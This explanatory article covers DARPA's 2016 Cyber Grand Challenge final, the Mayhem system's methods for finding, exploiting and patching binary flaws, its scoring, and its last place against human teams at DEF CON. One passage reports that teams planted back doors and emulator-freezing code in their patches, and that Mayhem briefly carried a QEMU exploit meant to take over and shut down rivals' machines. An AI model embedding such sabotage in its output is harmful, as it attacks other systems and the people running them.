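# The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final and David Brumley's winning Mayhem system

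## What was the Cyber Grand Challenge, and how was its final played?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking contest between computers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in October 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack its rivals' copies and repair its own. Mayhem, the entry of the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Over the following days, Mayhem played fourteen human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention at the same venue, and came last.

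The contest took its form from capture the flag (CTF), a game that hackers had played at DEF CON for more than twenty years. The flag is secret data on a computer that opponents try to steal. In the attack-and-defence version, every team starts with the same flawed programs, protects its own copies and attacks the other teams' copies. A team could protect a program perfectly by switching it off, so the organisers keep checking that each one still works.

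The programs come as binaries, the compiled form that a processor runs, without the source code that programmers write. DARPA's first practice programs included a buffer overflow, the textbook flaw, according to Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples* in the contest's public archive. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes for a name but copy in input of any length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code that the processor should run next. An exploit is an input that replaces that address with one the attacker chose. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, for instance by checking the name's length before copying it.

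### What DARPA wanted

Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager who launched the contest, had once been on a team that qualified for the DEF CON game. He wanted machines to play it because finding and fixing flaws took too long. In July 2016 he told reporters that an intruder can use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone else discovers it, and that vendors then take a median of 24 days to patch it. He wanted to cut that time "from a year to minutes or seconds", Pellerin (2016) reported for the Defense Department's news service.

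DARPA had spent $55 million on the programme by then. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director, said the goal was to escape "the reactive patch cycle we're living in today", in a statement that DARPA (2016) issued with the results. Walker described the primary goal as a "clear proof of principle". In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), he compared the final with the Wright brothers' first flight, which he conceded "didn't go very far".

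### From 104 teams to seven

DARPA gave seed money to seven teams, including ForAllSecure, and anyone else could enter at their own expense (DARPA, *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams*, 2014). In all, 104 teams registered. After two dry runs, 28 remained and competed in an online qualifier in June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs, while a human contest would typically set about ten over 48 hours (DARPA, 2015).

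The organisers knew of 590 flaws in those programs, and the machines collectively fixed all of them. That total combines the best result any machine achieved on each program, and Walker said that no single competitor came close to it. The machines proved a flaw in only 73 percent of the programs, but they could add general-purpose defences to a whole program without identifying its flaws, though such defences slow the program down. Walker was more impressed by point patches, which each fix one specific bug, and he said that the qualifier had produced some very effective ones.

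The top seven teams each received $750,000 to prepare for the final, where the prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA called the teams' machines cyber reasoning systems.

| Team | System | Who they were | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | Start-up from Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | Funded |
| TECHx | Xandra | The software-analysis company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Funded |
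| Shellphish | Mechaphish (in full, Mechanical Phish) | Hacking team from the University of California, Santa Barbara | Open |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | University of California, Berkeley, with the company Cyberhaven and Syracuse University | Funded |
| CSDS | Jima | Two researchers at the University of Idaho | Open |
| Deep Red | Rubeus | Engineers from the defence company Raytheon | Open |
| disekt | Crspy | Capture-the-flag players from Athens, Georgia | Open |

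The first three in the table took the prizes, in that order.

David Brumley was chief executive of ForAllSecure, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon and director of CyLab, the university's security institute, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*. He also mentored PPP, the university's human hacking team, so he had a stake in both sides when Mayhem went on to DEF CON. His co-founders, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alex Rebert, came from the same engineering department. The company had nine employees by the time of the final, and its technology grew out of more than a decade of research at the university, according to the event brochure, DARPA's *World’s First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. Brumley said that only a program's developer could currently check its security, and that he wanted everyone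 to be able to. That is a reason to work on binaries, since a buyer seldom has the source code.

### One round of the final

DARPA supplied each team with a computer that had about 1,000 Intel Xeon cores and 16 terabytes of memory. The teams installed their software and lost contact with it the day before the event. Dated entries in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013) show that the agency had considered allowing breaks for debugging and settled on full autonomy only in May 2016.

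The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs ask an operating system for services through system calls. Linux has more than three hundred, while DECREE had seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory, and fetch random bytes. A DECREE program could not open a file, and it always did the same thing when given the same input and starting conditions. All of this made DECREE programs much easier for other software to analyse. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members considered DECREE the biggest factor in making the contest possible with the technology of the day. The results may therefore not carry over fully to ordinary software.

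Contractors wrote the flawed programs, called challenge sets, and the final used 82 of them. Each was a small network service, such as file transfer or remote login, that used an invented protocol and had at least one planted flaw, usually a memory error, that an attacker could reach over the network. *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the guidance for these contractors from Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), called for a range of difficulty from challenging to beyond the state of the art. LegitBS ran the human contest at DEF CON and hosts a copy of DARPA's documentation. The rules allowed up to 30 challenge sets in play at once, but most rounds had 15.

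DARPA's computers acted as referee, and the competing machines could not attack each other or install patches directly. In each round, a machine downloaded any new programs, read the network traffic and the feedback from earlier rounds, and uploaded its exploits and patches for the referee to run and install. The referee could also apply traffic filters that the machines wrote, but most teams didn't use them for fear of slowing their programs down.

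An exploit had to take a standard form, called a proof of vulnerability, and there were two types. For Type 1, the referee named two numbers, and the attack had to crash the target with one of them in the instruction pointer, the part of the processor that holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in a second register. At least 20 bits of each had to match, according to LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*. An attacker with that much control could instead make the program run hostile code. Type 2 represented the theft of a secret. The attack had to return four consecutive bytes from a page of 4,096 random bytes, which the referee placed in every program and refilled for each connection. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the scoring designers' account, mentions a team whose machine guessed at the bytes when it had nothing better to send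 and was right once, at odds of about one in a million per guess.

The referee mixed these attacks in with its polls, which were automatic checks that a program still worked normally. Each program's authors had to supply a generator that could produce at least a million different polls, so there was little point in a patch that handled only the polls a machine had already seen.

Machines submitted patches as replacement binaries, under an unusual DARPA rule called consensus evaluation. If a machine uploaded a patch in round 20, the program was out of service in round 21, when every rival could download the new version to study it, copy it or prepare an attack on it. The patched program went live in round 22. The idea was that a patch should hold up even when opponents can read it, but it is doubtful how far the rule tested that. Teams could add code to their patches that crashed or clogged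 a rival's analysis tools. For fear of this, Shellphish did not run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches, and it knew of no other team that ran such analysis. Price and colleagues found no case of one machine exploiting a flaw that another's patch had introduced by accident, but they learned that several teams had put back doors in their patches to punish anyone who copied them.

The final lasted about 9 hours 12 minutes. According to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, play began at 16:00:45 UTC, nine in the morning in Las Vegas, and ended at 01:13:17 UTC after 96 rounds. Each round took a little under six minutes on average, including breaks. Press accounts give the duration as eight, ten or eleven hours, and DARPA has published "more than eight", "almost 10" and "nearly twelve". The figures differ partly because the machines began in the morning without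 an audience. At five in the afternoon DARPA opened a three-hour show that replayed the earlier rounds and caught up with live play towards the end. Some accounts, including Shellphish's, count 95 rounds, probably because the numbering starts at zero.

### How a machine earned points

In every round, each machine received a score for each challenge set in play:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

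The final result was the sum of all these scores. The three terms worked as follows.

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for passing the polls and one for performance. A patch could add 5 percent to running time or memory use, or 20 percent to file size, before the performance mark began to fall.
- Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the machine's copy during the round, and 1 if any rival did.
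- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine exploited. Two successes out of six gave 1.33, and six gave 2.

A machine that kept a program running perfectly, prevented anyone from exploiting it and exploited all six rivals therefore earned 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 points. A machine that left the program unchanged earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points in a round when nobody exploited it, and 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = 100 in a round when somebody did.

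Many people know this formula from a blog post by fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous security researcher who wanted to know how Mayhem had won despite stalling partway through the final. The broadcast had shown two contradictory formulas, so fuzyll pieced together the right one from a small graphic in the event brochure and the rules of the qualifier. Shellphish's article later confirmed it. DARPA had already published the formula in its list of questions and answers, although the post says it wasn't there. Answer 58 set it out in March 2014, and answer 184 added the multiplication by 100. But DARPA never published, before the final, the exact curve by which a slow or bloated patch lost points. Teams had to infer it from practice matches, and Price and colleagues concede that some got it wrong.

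The performance score also failed in one of its purposes, which was to favour patches for individual flaws over general defences, which use more time and memory. The challenge programs were so small that even a modest addition could ruin the score, so the organisers had padded each one with a PDF file and a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams discovered in testing that they could remove the padding and use the time and memory saved for general defences.

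Patching a program lost a team points at first, because a program scored nothing while it was out of service. In *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), LegitBS gave an example to the human players at DEF CON, who used the same format. An attack begins to succeed in round 17, and the victim uploads a patch in round 20. By DARPA's formula, a victim with no successful attacks of its own scores 100 points a round up to round 20, nothing in round 21 and, if the patch is sound, 200 a round from then on. It makes up the loss by the end of round 22 and is ahead from round 23. If nobody had been attacking, the same patch would have lost the team 200 points without any later gain.

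In the qualifier, the organisers ran their own attacks against every submission, and a machine that returned a program unchanged scored zero for it. Price and colleagues dropped those attacks for the final because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs, which would soon have made attacks written in advance useless. In the final, only a rival's exploit could lower a machine's security score.

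## How did Mayhem find, exploit and patch flaws?

Mayhem started as a research system at Carnegie Mellon. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012), Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, including Brumley and Rebert, set out to build a tool that finds exploitable bugs in a binary and produces a working exploit for each one. Ubuntu's bug tracker listed more than 90,000 open bugs at the time, and working exploits would show developers which ones to fix first and rule out false alarms. Unlike the group's earlier system, AEG, Mayhem did not need a program's source code.

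### Solving for an input

Mayhem's core was symbolic execution, a way of working out which input makes a program reach a given piece of code. Tyler Nighswander, who worked on Mayhem for the contest, explained it with a small program that prints a message only if its two inputs equal 42 and 31337.

One way to look for those inputs is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches what happens. If each input is a 32-bit number, a random pair is right about once in 18 billion billion tries. Good fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code, so they can leave the 42 in place while they vary the other number. Each number still takes billions of guesses on average.

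Symbolic execution runs the program with unknowns, say x and y, in place of the inputs. At the first test it records that the program continues only if x = 42, and at the next, only if y = 31337. A program called a solver then finds values that satisfy both conditions.

Real programs contain thousands of tests. Whenever one depends on the input, the analysis has to cover both outcomes. If f stands for the conditions so far and e for the new test, one path continues with f ∧ e (both hold) and the other with f ∧ ¬e (f holds and e does not). Twenty such tests in a row can produce over a million paths.

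Some earlier tools followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each new path, which could mean repeating millions of instructions. Others avoided this repetition by copying the state of the analysis at every branch, but the copies soon filled the memory. Mayhem made copies until it reached a memory limit and then saved some paths to disk. A saved path took only about 30 kilobytes, because it held the conditions but not the program's full state. To resume a path, Mayhem found an input that satisfied the conditions and ran the program normally on that input to the point where the path had left off. Cha and colleagues called this hybrid symbolic execution. In an hour-long test on MiniShare, a Windows program, it was ten times as fast as following one path at a time.

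Programs are also hard to analyze when the input determines which memory address they read. For example, a program may convert a letter to lower case by using the letter's code as a position in a table of 256 entries. Analyzing only one position misses all the others, but treating the whole memory as unknown produces formulas that take too long to solve. The first version of Mayhem analyzed only one position, so it often failed to build an exploit.

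The published version used the solver to find the lowest and highest memory positions that the input could reach, and put only that range into the formula. It then looked for runs of values that fell on a straight line. The table for converting characters to lower case has three such runs, because the codes for capital letters go up by 32 and the codes before and after them stay the same. Three entries could therefore replace 256. Mayhem still picked a single address when the program was writing to memory or when the range was too long.

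Cha and colleagues tested Mayhem on 29 vulnerable programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, and it produced an exploit for every one. The quickest exploit took two seconds and the slowest nearly four hours. Twelve of the programs, including all seven on Windows, could be exploited only with the new treatment of memory. Two of the flaws were previously unknown.

To get these results, though, the team gave Mayhem a hint for each program, such as the length of the input or its first few characters. For ten programs, the hint came from an input that already caused a crash. When the team shortened the hints for six programs, removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem miss the bug within the time limit. The exploits also were not designed to bypass the standard defences of modern operating systems. Mayhem needed a hand-written model of every system call that a program might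 use. It had about 30 for Linux, which was too few for large programs, but the contest's DECREE system had only seven calls.

### Combining the two methods

ForAllSecure spent thousands of hours over two years preparing Mayhem for the contest. Ned Williamson, a member of the team, wrote in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that much of that work went into the symbolic executor. But Brumley (2018) wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that looking for the best single technique had been "the wrong thing to do". Mayhem ran several techniques side by side, and each passed useful inputs to the others. One of them searched near known crashes, because bugs are often found close together.

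Fuzzing is much faster per run than symbolic execution because it simply runs the program, but it gets stuck at checks that require an exact value. Suppose Nighswander's program, instead of printing a message, reads a name into a buffer that is too short. A fuzzer will probably never get past the checks for 42 and 31337, but the solver immediately finds an input that passes both. Starting from that input, the fuzzer only has to try longer names and soon causes a crash.

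Brumley reported that Mayhem found 67 percent of its bugs with fuzzing and 33 percent with symbolic execution. He pointed out that these figures credit only the method that made the final discovery, which would be fuzzing in the example just given, and that the symbolic executor had often reached a promising part of the code before the fuzzer took over. So the figures don't measure how many bugs either method would have found alone.

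### From a crash to an exploit

A crash was enough to score in the qualifier, but the final required a proof of vulnerability. The 2012 version of Mayhem could already find inputs that took control of a program. To the conditions that led to a bug, it added the conditions for an exploit, such as the instruction pointer holding an address the attacker chose. An input that satisfied all of them was an exploit, and if the solver found none, Mayhem kept searching. The contest's Type 1 proof fits this scheme well, since the added conditions would use the referee's two numbers.

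Mechaphish also traced each crash symbolically, then tried to exploit it with methods for four kinds of crash. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) reported in *Mechanical Phish* that Mechaphish exploited 15 of the 82 programs, more than any other machine. They blamed some misses on errors in their code, but also thought this "bag of techniques" was too limited. A human attacker will often use other functions of a program first to arrange its memory, then trigger the bug. Mechaphish could not go back and do that, so it depended on the fuzzer producing a crash with the memory already suitably arranged.

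None of these systems used a language model. People wrote the rules for recognising a bug and turning it into an exploit, as Williamson noted in ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, and the machines applied them by search and calculation. By contrast, DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025 in collaboration with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of that contest. One finalist, the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025), describes its system as "LLM-powered".

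### Changing a program without its source code

To patch a binary, a machine has to alter compiled code. There are three common ways to do it, each with its own cost.

- **Overwriting instructions in place** adds nothing to the program, but the new code has to fit into the space of the old.
- **A detour** replaces an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere, which does its work and jumps back. It is less likely to break the program, but the jumps take time and the new code takes up memory.
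- **Rebuilding** means translating the whole binary back into a form that a tool can edit, changing it, and producing a new binary. The result can run nearly as fast as the original. However, addresses change when code moves, and in a binary an address looks like any other number. If the tool mistakes one for the other, the program may break.

Mayhem used detours, also called hot patches, and its own rebuilding system, according to a Tufts University student paper by Musca that drew on the company's blog.

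Mayhem first applied general hardening, which Brumley compared to seat belts, and then added patches for the specific crashes it found. One example of hardening is a stack canary, a value that the program places next to a return address and checks before using that address. An overflow that reaches the address will usually have changed the canary first, so the check fails and the program stops.

Mayhem also used inputs from its search for bugs to test its patches. Most inputs from fuzzing and symbolic execution do not crash the program, and a patched version should respond to them as the original does, in about the same time. Mayhem began generating these tests as soon as it received a program. It made several patched versions, replayed the tests on each, and compared how well they worked and how fast they ran. The tests covered only behaviour that the search had reached, so a patch could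 pass all of them and still fail one of the referee's polls.

### Whether to field a patch

Installing even a perfect patch took the program offline for a round, so having a patch was not enough reason to use it. Rebert, the team's captain, said on ForAllSecure's podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the best strategy would have been to look one round ahead and see whether anyone was going to exploit the program. He recalled that fewer than half of the programs were ever exploited.

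Mayhem had to estimate the chance of an attack from what it could observe. If it found a bug within two seconds, other machines would probably find it too. The referee also reported when a machine's program crashed, which meant a competitor had found a bug, though not necessarily an exploit.

Mayhem then weighed the chance of an attack against the patch's overhead. If a patch made a program 500 percent slower and Mayhem expected no attack, it left the patch out, Brumley said on ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019). Even an overhead of 5 percent could lead it to keep the original program.

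Suppose a patch adds 15 percent to a program's running time and this cuts its availability to about 70 percent. Leaving aside points for attacks on others, a patched program that nobody can exploit earns 0.7 × 200 = 140 points a round. The original earns 100 points in a round when it is exploited and 200 when it is not. The running totals are as follows.

| Round | Under attack, unpatched | Under attack, patched | Not attacked, unpatched | Not attacked, patched |
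|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (patch offline) | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 140 | 400 | 140 |
| 3 | 300 | 280 | 600 | 280 |
| 4 | 400 | 420 | 800 | 420 |

If the program is under attack, the patch makes up for the lost round within three rounds of going live. If nobody is attacking, the machine loses 200 points at once and another 60 in every later round.

In practice, it is uncertain which case applies. If p is the chance that somebody exploits the unpatched program in any given round, the program scores an average of 200 − 100p a round without the patch, so 140 is an improvement only if p is above 60 percent. The offline round raises that threshold. If the program stays in play for ten rounds after that, patching gives a higher total only when 10 × 140 is more than 11 × (200 − 100p), which requires p to be above about 73 percent. For a patch with no overhead, the threshold is about 18 percent.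 A machine that could make low-overhead patches could therefore justify fielding them on much weaker evidence.

Jack Davidson, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who worked on Xandra, calculated in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* how many points each machine gained or lost by patching. Mayhem lost 477 points on programs that no machine exploited and gained 8,849 on the others, a net gain of 8,372. Xandra had a net gain of 1,630. The other five machines would have scored higher without patching. Mayhem's figure probably overstates how well it chose patches, because it submitted none while it was stalled and so had fewer chances to make a bad one.

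ForAllSecure also tried to get its rivals to patch too much. The team expected some machines to patch any program that crashed, so when Mayhem found a crash it couldn't exploit, it sent the input that caused the crash to the other machines anyway.

### How Xandra and Mechaphish differed

Xandra and Mechaphish looked for bugs in much the same way as Mayhem. Both paired symbolic execution with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer released by Michal Zalewski of Google. Xandra used GrammaTech's own symbolic engine, Grace. Mechaphish used angr, an open-source toolkit from Santa Barbara, to follow the inputs AFL had found and look for branches it had missed.

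Xandra's makers put particular effort into the network traffic, which included thousands of the referee's polls. Recorded conversations with a program are good starting points for fuzzing, but many are repetitive, so Xandra kept only those that reached new code. Some programs also issue a random login code and expect the user to send it back, so they reject a replayed conversation because it contains the old code. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra dealt with this by looking for text that appeared in both sides of the recorded conversation but not in the program's new replies, then tried replacing it with text from the new replies.

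The systems differed more in how they patched. Xandra, like Mayhem, combined general defences with patches for specific bugs. It rebuilt programs with a tool called Zipr, and its main defence protected the return from a function to the code that called it. Xandra put a one-byte marker at each valid return address and made the program check for the marker before returning. If an attacker had changed the return address to a place without a marker, the program stopped. To save time, Xandra left out the check wherever it could prove that the return was safe.

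By Davidson's count, a rival got past Xandra's defences only once, on one program in one round. Xandra ranked first of the seven in preventing exploits, according to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018), although the team had given defence only 10 percent of the machine's computing resources and attack 80 percent.

Mechaphish patched programs using only general hardening, not the information it had gathered about their bugs. It encrypted return addresses, restricted where jumps could go, and checked outgoing data for leaks. To offset some of the resulting slowdown, it also optimised the original code, which the organisers had mostly compiled without optimisation. It normally rebuilt the whole program and used detours if the rebuilt version didn't work.

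Mechaphish's patches also contained an instruction that froze QEMU, a widely used computer emulator, in case a rival used it to analyse them. During the final, the instruction froze the organisers' visualisation system. Brumley said that ForAllSecure had originally put a QEMU exploit in Mayhem's patches that would have let Mayhem take over a rival's machine and switch it off. The team removed the exploit on the last day before the contest, after DARPA clarified that the rules did not allow it. Mayhem never examined its rivals' patches.

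The decision about when to patch hurt Mechaphish most. A few hours before the final, its team, Shellphish, was still choosing between fielding every patch as soon as it was ready and waiting until Mechaphish had an exploit for the program, on the assumption that rivals would find one at about the same time. The team was confident in its patches and chose to field them at once. When Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later simulated the other strategy, Mechaphish scored 271,506 points, enough for first place. They added that this was easy to see afterwards, but that nobody knew before the game how many programs the machines would exploit.

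## How did Mayhem win the machine final and then come last against humans?

Mayhem won the machine final with 270,042 points, 1,464 fewer than Mechaphish scored in that later simulation. The totals are hard to judge by themselves because a machine earned points just for keeping its programs running. fuzyll calculated that a contestant that never patched or attacked anything would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

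He calculated this figure from DARPA's data for every program in every round. For each program, his imaginary do-nothing contestant received 100 points in a round if any machine had exploited a rival's copy, and 200 if none had. The table totals his round-by-round figures for two periods, before and after Mayhem stopped gaining on this contestant.

| Contestant | Rounds 0–37 | Rounds 38–95 | Total |
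|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 110,327 | 159,715 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 101,498 | 160,538 | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | 98,400 | 160,100 | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish | 101,477 | 152,975 | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 94,084 | 157,675 | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 90,963 | 156,571 | 247,534 |
| Jima | 89,445 | 156,992 | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 91,799 | 144,449 | 236,248 |

He cautioned that he took the organisers' scores on trust and may have missed some attacks that would have worked on an unpatched program. If a machine sent an exploit only after all its rivals had patched, the exploit failed against everyone and he didn't count it. The true baseline could therefore be lower. But to fall behind Mechaphish, it would have to lose more than 4,048 points, which means 41 more cases of a program being open to attack in a given round. His figures imply 259 such cases out of 1,422, so he would need to have missed about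 one for every six he found. Running all the attacks again would settle the question, but he didn't have time.

Doing nothing scored so well because the machines exploited so few programs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a paper by members of the Mechaphish team, reports that they exploited only 20 of 87. Its introduction puts the total at 82, which matches the number of programs in the final. By either count, more than three-quarters of the programs were safe without a patch, so patching them could only lose points.

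Some of the programs contained copies of famous flaws. Six of the seven machines patched and exploited the copy of the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003 (Zurier, 2016, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*). Six also patched a copy of Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory, but only one could exploit it. Only Mechaphish found a third historic bug, Crackaddr, and Xandra found a bug that the organisers didn't know about, according to TechBeacon.

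In fuzyll's view, the game was sound, and the baseline showed how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to exploit it and repair it. The organisers' own attacks had counted in the qualifier, and he argued that without them in the final, only machines that could do both would score consistently. His argument is fair, but under this design the final tested the machines' defences only against six rather weak attackers.

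### How Mayhem built its lead

Mayhem took the lead in round 7 and never lost it. From round 7 to round 29, it gained 11,793 points relative to the do-nothing baseline, slightly more than its final margin of 11,542.

Rounds 9 to 24 were the busiest of the contest. The machines were exploiting five to seven of the 15 programs at a time, and a contestant without patches lost 100 points on each exploited program. In round 22, doing nothing would have earned 2,400 points, while Mayhem earned 3,219. Fifteen programs that work perfectly and resist every attack are worth 3,000 points, so a higher score has to include successful attacks on others. Mayhem scored more than 3,000 in each of 14 rounds.

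Mayhem also avoided disasters. In its worst round, it scored 358 points below the baseline. Rubeus was 5,437 points ahead of the baseline after round 23, but in rounds 26 to 29 it scored 6,314 fewer than it would have by doing nothing. TechBeacon blamed a patch that slowed the software it was meant to protect. Mechaphish lost 4,892 points against the baseline in rounds 40 to 42. If it had matched the baseline in those three rounds, it would have finished above the baseline overall.

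### Why the stall did not cost the win

According to fuzyll, Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. His table suggests the trouble started earlier, since Mayhem never beat the baseline after round 37. In rounds 71 to 94 its score equalled the baseline exactly, as expected of a machine with no patches in play and no successful attacks.

TechBeacon speculated that Mayhem had deliberately become inactive because it judged further patching too risky. Mayhem did weigh such risks, but a choice not to patch would not explain why its attacks stopped too. TechBeacon also described a late recovery, but any such recovery earned nothing, because Mayhem finished the last round 100 points below the baseline.

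The stall did little harm because idle programs kept earning points. From round 38 on, Mayhem collected more points than every rival except Xandra. Xandra made up only 823 of the 8,829 points it was behind. At that rate, about 14 points a round, Xandra would have needed more than 500 further rounds to catch up.

Mayhem was also lucky in its timing. In rounds 30 to 57 the machines never exploited more than two programs at once, and after that never more than four, so even a machine that was working properly had little to gain. Some press coverage got this part wrong, including techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, which reports that Mayhem scored zero in a number of later rounds. Its lowest score in those rounds was 1,800, in the last round, when only 11 programs were in play.

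### Against fourteen human teams

The DEF CON contest ran from 5 to 7 August, starting the day after the machine final. LegitBS had announced a year earlier that it would invite the winning machine, and it rebuilt the game to make that possible. Every program ran on DECREE. The human teams, like the machines, had to upload their exploits and patches to a referee, though they could also do this through a web page.

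The new format gave the human players more to keep track of. They could see every patch the 15 teams deployed, and had to work out which exploits would still work against which teams. A PPP member who goes by Eyre said the Carnegie Mellon team had written tools for this, including a small fuzzing system.

PPP won with 113,555 points, followed by b1o0p with 98,891 and DEFKOR with 97,468. Mayhem came last with 72,047, behind the lowest human team's 73,368. These are the corrected scores LegitBS (2016) published after the event. LegitBS had to rescore the game because, contrary to what it had told some teams, its system did not rerun exploits in later rounds.

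ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* misreports the scores. Its host, Vamosi, said that PPP had 133,000 points and that the team just above Mayhem was only 300 points ahead, but the real gap was 1,321. Brumley published the correct scores in 2018 and wrote that they showed Mayhem had been "competitive".

Mayhem's total was 63 percent of PPP's, but that percentage makes Mayhem look closer to PPP than it was. If LegitBS kept DARPA's formula along with its format, a team whose programs worked normally earned at least 100 points on each of them per round, even while every other team was breaking in. Nobody seems to have calculated how many points a team would have earned in this contest by doing nothing. If it was 60,000, PPP would have earned 53,555 points by its own skill and Mayhem 12,047, less than a quarter as much. The point gaps between teams are a better guide, because subtracting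 one total from another removes the shared baseline. Mayhem was close to the weakest human teams and 41,508 points behind PPP, the best one.

### Why Mayhem came last

The human contest suited a machine less well. Nighswander, who captained PPP against the machine he had helped build, recalled that DEF CON had at most about a dozen programs, all very hard. Most programs in the machine final had been easy or of medium difficulty. With so few programs at DEF CON, a machine gained little from being able to search dozens at once.

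Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues saw a more basic limit. At DEF CON, the automated systems often could not work out a program's logic, so they could not produce the inputs needed to reach a vulnerable state. For instance, a flaw might be reachable only after someone had won a game or completed a sensible series of commands.

In both contests, each team received a record of the network traffic sent to its programs. Teams could use these records to find a rival's exploit and build their own version. At DEF CON, the records also had a technical fault that swapped sender and receiver, so an exploit that PPP had sent to Mayhem appeared as one that Mayhem had sent to PPP. PPP's players noticed and read the records the other way round, but Mayhem could not interpret them.

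Nighswander traced the fault to secrecy. DARPA's organisers feared that details of their system would leak, so LegitBS had to build its own to the same specification, without a proper chance to test it with Mayhem. Rebert spent much of one night adapting Mayhem to the swapped records, and it then found a few more crashes.

Ned Williamson, who was also on both teams, thought that the contest never gave a clear picture of how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. Mayhem finished only 1,321 points behind the next team, so the fault could easily account for last place. It is much less likely to account for the gap to PPP, given how hard the programs were. The result was not purely bad luck either, since every human team faced the same faulty records, and Rebert himself said that machines are "not very flexible".

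Rebert's repair also complicates the claim that Mayhem played by itself. LegitBS congratulated it as "the first autonomous computer system to play DEF CON CTF". In DARPA's final, nobody could touch the machines, which Team Shellphish considered key because it forced the contestants to turn their techniques into algorithms. At DEF CON, the organisers relaxed the rules and let people work on Mayhem's team. Some of them only watched over the machine, but Rebert changed what it was able to find. Mayhem may still have produced its exploits by itself, but it earned its final score with an engineer available to fix it.

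Brumley wrote that Mayhem was beating some of the teams on two of the three days. LegitBS reported that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams "many times throughout the game". Rebert made the more modest claim that Mayhem was "not last all the time" but second or third from last. The three accounts agree if "some of the teams" means one or two. All three may rest on the standings during play, which LegitBS later had to correct.

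Shellphish instead used Mechaphish to help its human players, and the team finished tenth with 78,044 points. Rebert pointed out that such a result is hard to interpret because nobody can tell whether the people or the machine deserves the credit.

Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues later measured the effect of human help directly. Their system, Mechaphish, prompted people without hacking experience to use a program, then started its own search from their inputs. With their help, it found 56 bugs in a set of 85 programs, up from 36.

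### The bug that PPP could not exploit

Mayhem beat the best human team once, on a program called LEGIT_00004, which kept a small file system in memory. The program's author had planted a flaw and did not expect Mayhem to find it. Mayhem instead found an accidental flaw in the program's copy command, which could write a single zero byte in the wrong place.

George Hotz, a PPP player who had become known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, had found the same bug. Eyre remembered him saying it looked really annoying to exploit. He was still working on it when Mayhem began exploiting the bug against PPP. In outline, the stray byte changed a stored address, which made the program put its next input where it could overwrite a return address. Mayhem could then control which code ran next.

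Accounts of how long this took differ widely. Brumley wrote that Mayhem did it in "a fraction of a second", while one of Nighswander's slides gives 105 minutes. They almost certainly mean the same exploit. Brumley doesn't name the program, but like Nighswander and Eyre, he describes code that PPP suspected was vulnerable and could not exploit until Mayhem did.

ForAllSecure's own log supports the longer time. Security Boulevard's *Case Study* (2016), a copy of a post from the company's blog, lists the program's release at 14:10:25, the first crash at 14:32:28 and the first crash that Mayhem could turn into an exploit at 15:55:26, one hour and 45 minutes after the release. Mayhem spent most of that time finding the right crash, and the last calculation may have taken a fraction of a second.

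Mayhem's patches also impressed its opponents. Nighswander knew they contained no back doors, so PPP sometimes copied one, and he saw other teams do the same.

### AI at DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

Language models had little success at DEF CON at first. Anthropic tried its model Claude on the qualifier in April 2025, and it solved none of the challenges. At the final that August, a member of the team Blue Water brought an AI tool that completed one challenge in record time, Georgia Tech reported. The organisers acknowledged it at the closing ceremony. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight*, Blue Water came second to a joint team that included PPP, and it was PPP's fourth win in a row.

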